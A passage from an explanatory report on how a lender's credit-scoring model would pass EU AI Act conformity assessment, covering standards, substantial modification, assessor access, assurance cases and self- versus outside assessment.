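EN 18286 took about eight and a half months from the end of its enquiry to its citation. If the human oversight draft, whose comment period closed in October 2026, takes as long, the Commission will cite it around July 2027. The lender would then have less than five months to adapt before its duties begin.

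### The dispute over speed

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted measures to speed up the standards. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, one measure allows a draft that passes its enquiry vote to be published without the usual formal vote.

The case for the shortcut is that providers cannot prepare for standards that do not yet exist, and that the late drafts have already delayed the law. The shortcut also keeps one safeguard, because a draft as unpopular as the first version of EN 18286 would not qualify for it.

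The argument against skipping the formal vote is that national members would lose the chance to judge the text after the committee has dealt with their comments. A draft could narrowly pass its enquiry vote, receive a thousand comments and change considerably, and nobody would vote on the result. The drafting is also hard to follow from outside because, as ETUC notes, all the projects are subject to confidentiality requirements. The complaint behind the European Ombudsman's inquiry concerned how inclusive the process was.

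Consumer groups had some influence on EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer organisation ANEC took part from the beginning and argued for clear requirements. The formal vote closed about four and a half months after the enquiry. Skipping the vote would have saved less time than that, because the committee spent part of the period on the comments.

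### The lender's route

Suppose the lender trained the model itself, which makes it both provider and deployer, and wants to start using it in January 2028.

1. It sets up a quality management system, probably by following EN 18286. If it is a bank that already meets EU rules on internal governance, the Act treats most of this duty as fulfilled, but not the parts on risk management, monitoring and incident reports.
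2. It writes the technical documentation, which covers the model's purpose, design, data, tests and monitoring. Small and mid-sized companies can use a simplified form that the Commission has to provide.
3. It tests the model. It might check 2,995 forms for misread fields, measure errors on 10,000 past borrowers, test 1,000 refusal letters and run the trial with 94 loan officers. The Act prescribes none of these tests, so the lender has to explain why they are appropriate.
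4. Its own staff carry out the three tasks of internal control. The lender then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark, which signals compliance with EU law, and registers the system in an EU database.
5. As deployer, it assesses the model's effects on fundamental rights before using it. It can refer to its existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it.
6. It monitors the model in use. The Commission has to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

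The lender declares conformity on its own responsibility, and no outside body has to approve the declaration. But a regulator can later ask for the documents and reject the lender's conclusions.

Jacobs and colleagues criticise internal control because the provider checks its quality management only once, whereas a notified body has to keep it under surveillance. The lender must keep monitoring its model, but no outside assessor regularly checks whether it does.

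### Assessment after a change

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance, or one that alters the system's intended purpose.

The European Commission's text expressly exempts changes from a new assessment if the provider has planned and documented them for a system that keeps learning in use. The lender's trees learn only when staff retrain them, but the general definition probably exempts planned retraining too. The lender could state in its documentation that it will retrain the trees each January on the latest loans, with the same inputs, and release the new version only if it passes the original tests. The lender would need a new assessment if it replaced the trees with a language model that reads bank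 statements, or if it used the scores to choose tenants, which would change the system's purpose.

A plan for changes needs fixed limits. If it allows the share of defaulters caught to fall by one percentage point with each yearly version, that share could drop from 60 to 50 per cent in ten years without a new assessment. The lender can prevent this by comparing every version with the results in the original declaration.

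Spain's AI supervisor covers substantial modification in AESIA's *Conformity assessment guideline*. The German engineering association VDE expects prEN 18285 to deal with it too.

### What an assessor needs to see

An assessor's access determines which claims it can check.

| What the assessor wants to know | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Whether correcting the stated reasons would reverse a refusal | Applicants' records and the ability to run the model |
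| Whether the model relied on information it would not have in use | Training and test data |
| Whether shuffled repayment records change the explanations | Training data and the training program |
| Whether small errors in a form could ever reverse a decision | The file containing the trees or the network's weights |
| Whether officers notice wrong scores | Loan officers, their usual screens and prepared files |
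| Whether performance has declined since release | Logs and later repayment records |

Running the model through the provider's server is the easiest option to arrange, but the provider could cheat by connecting the assessor to a different model. The assessor can compare the model's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from its file, with that of the version that makes real decisions. Someone still has to confirm which file the lender's software uses.

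According to Bluenote Logic's copy of Annex VII of the Act, notified bodies can see all the training, validation and test data, if necessary through a remote connection. If the provider's tests do not satisfy them, they carry out their own. They can examine the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable means have failed.

Data from the provider may not be enough to assess a model, because the provider may have adjusted the model until it did well on the provider's own test set. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from the notified bodies for medical devices, therefore asks for high-quality independent datasets as well as access to manufacturers' data. For a credit model, an independent dataset might come from another lender, although its borrowers and loan terms could differ.

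Outside auditors also face a problem when testing for discrimination. The 2026 regulation lets providers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when other data is not enough, but forbids them to give other parties the data or access to it. An outside auditor could write the test and have the lender run it, but would then have to trust the lender to run it properly.

No notified body assesses the lender, so an auditor it hires voluntarily does not have these rights of access and gets only what the contract allows. Public authorities have stronger powers. Under the 2026 regulation, for example, an equality body that needs the lender's documentation can request it through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act.

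### Assurance cases

An assurance case sets out the argument that connects test results to the conclusion that a system meets a requirement. It states a main claim, the smaller claims that would together establish it, and the evidence for each. The argument is needed because even many test results do not by themselves show that the system meets the requirement. Engineers have long used assurance cases for safety in fields such as nuclear power and aviation.

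The lender's main claim might be "Refused applicants receive the real reasons for the decision in terms they can follow". The case could rest on four smaller claims:

- The stated reasons would reverse the refusal. Evidence: 970 of 1,000 letters passed.
- The explanation program analyses the same model that made the decision. Evidence: the fingerprints match in every sampled case.
- The letters contain no unnecessary reasons. Evidence: a program removed each reason in turn and checked whether the rest still reversed the refusal.
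- Applicants understand the letters. Evidence: none yet.

This layout makes the missing evidence obvious, whereas a reader could easily overlook it in a 300-page test report. An assurance case also suits explainability because the lender can combine several measures without averaging them into one score.

The main weakness is that the people who write the case usually want it to succeed and may collect only evidence in its favour. The lender could ask someone else to list ways the main claim could be false. That person might notice that the sample contained few self-employed applicants, or that the letters did not mention that officers had overridden some scores. The lender would then have to answer each doubt with evidence or narrow its claim.

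### Frameworks in preparation

Several documents under development would make assessments more uniform. VDE describes one of them, prEN 18285, as covering the phases of an assessment, the types of evidence and the roles of those involved. This standard could specify whether a lender has to keep the raw results of its letter test or only a summary.

ISO/IEC 42007 will guide organisations that design assessment schemes, the rules that several assessors follow when they check the same kind of system. A credit industry association could use it to set up a scheme for lending models, but would still have to choose the measures and thresholds. The draft had won approval with comments by February 2026, and Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July.

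ISO/IEC 26582 would contain requirements as well as guidance, but only for functional correctness. It could help the lender show that its scores are good enough, but it would not cover the lender's explanations. None of these three projects is specifically about explainability.

CEN and CENELEC published a technical report on AI conformity assessment in 2024. According to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence*, the report identifies gaps in existing schemes and discusses how hard it is to choose measures and to turn definitions into something assessors can apply.

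### What trials have found

In 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation ran a Global AI Assurance Pilot that paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. In its report, the foundation advised testers to work out which risks matter for each application and warned that suitable test data rarely exists in advance. It also recommended checking a system's intermediate steps as well as its final output, and being careful when using language models as judges.

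Most of this advice concerns selection and determination, the early steps of an assessment. The pilot was meant to develop testing practice and did not certify the systems. It had about one tester for each organisation, so it could not show whether two assessors would reach the same verdict.

New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, which weakens the requirement and makes it unclear whether an employer without a published audit is exempt or breaking the law.

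### Self-assessment and outside assessment

Self-assessment takes less work than assessment by an outside body. The lender's clerks already spend about 250 hours checking 2,995 forms. The trial, in which 94 officers spend four minutes on each of 40 files, takes about another 250 hours. An outside body that repeated both would double the work and would first have to learn how the lender's software operates.

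An outside assessor, however, could repeat only part of the work. Rechecking 300 randomly chosen forms would take 25 hours, and the assessor could be fairly sure of finding a mistake if the clerks had overlooked one in every 100 forms. The assessor could also rerun the letter test on a fresh sample, which takes little more than computing time.

It is not clear whether a company's own developers or an outside body would be more competent to assess explainability. A lender's developers, for example, know its model best but may never have designed a trial with users. An outside body may have tested many systems, but there is no agreed measure of explainability for it to have mastered. Accreditation can confirm that an assessor is competent to apply a method, but not that the method measures explainability.

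Notified bodies for AI may also be scarce. In May 2026, Team-NB warned that authorities might not start designating them until early 2027, leaving less than two years to finish designation and then assess the medical devices. As a stopgap, the 2026 regulation lets notified bodies under existing product laws assess AI if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

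Independence is the strongest argument for outside assessment. A lender that tests its own model after spending two years on it has good reason to choose a lenient threshold or retest until the model passes. But providers choose and pay their notified bodies, which gives those bodies a commercial reason not to be strict. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the contracts between them. Accreditation and public supervision reduce the problem, and random assignment of assessors would reduce it further.

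Outsiders could check both kinds of assessment more easily if the standards were free to read. An applicant who is refused a loan may learn that the lender follows EN 18286, a standard on quality management, but she would have to buy it to find out what that involves. Free access would help consumer groups and journalists more than most applicants. Anyone checking a lender would also need its measures, thresholds and results, which the standard does not contain.

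A reasonable compromise for credit models would be for the lender to assess its own model, publish its criteria before testing, and let an outsider check a random sample of the evidence. The Act does not require this, but a lender can arrange it voluntarily. The Commission can go further and require notified bodies to carry out all or part of the assessment for credit scoring. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.
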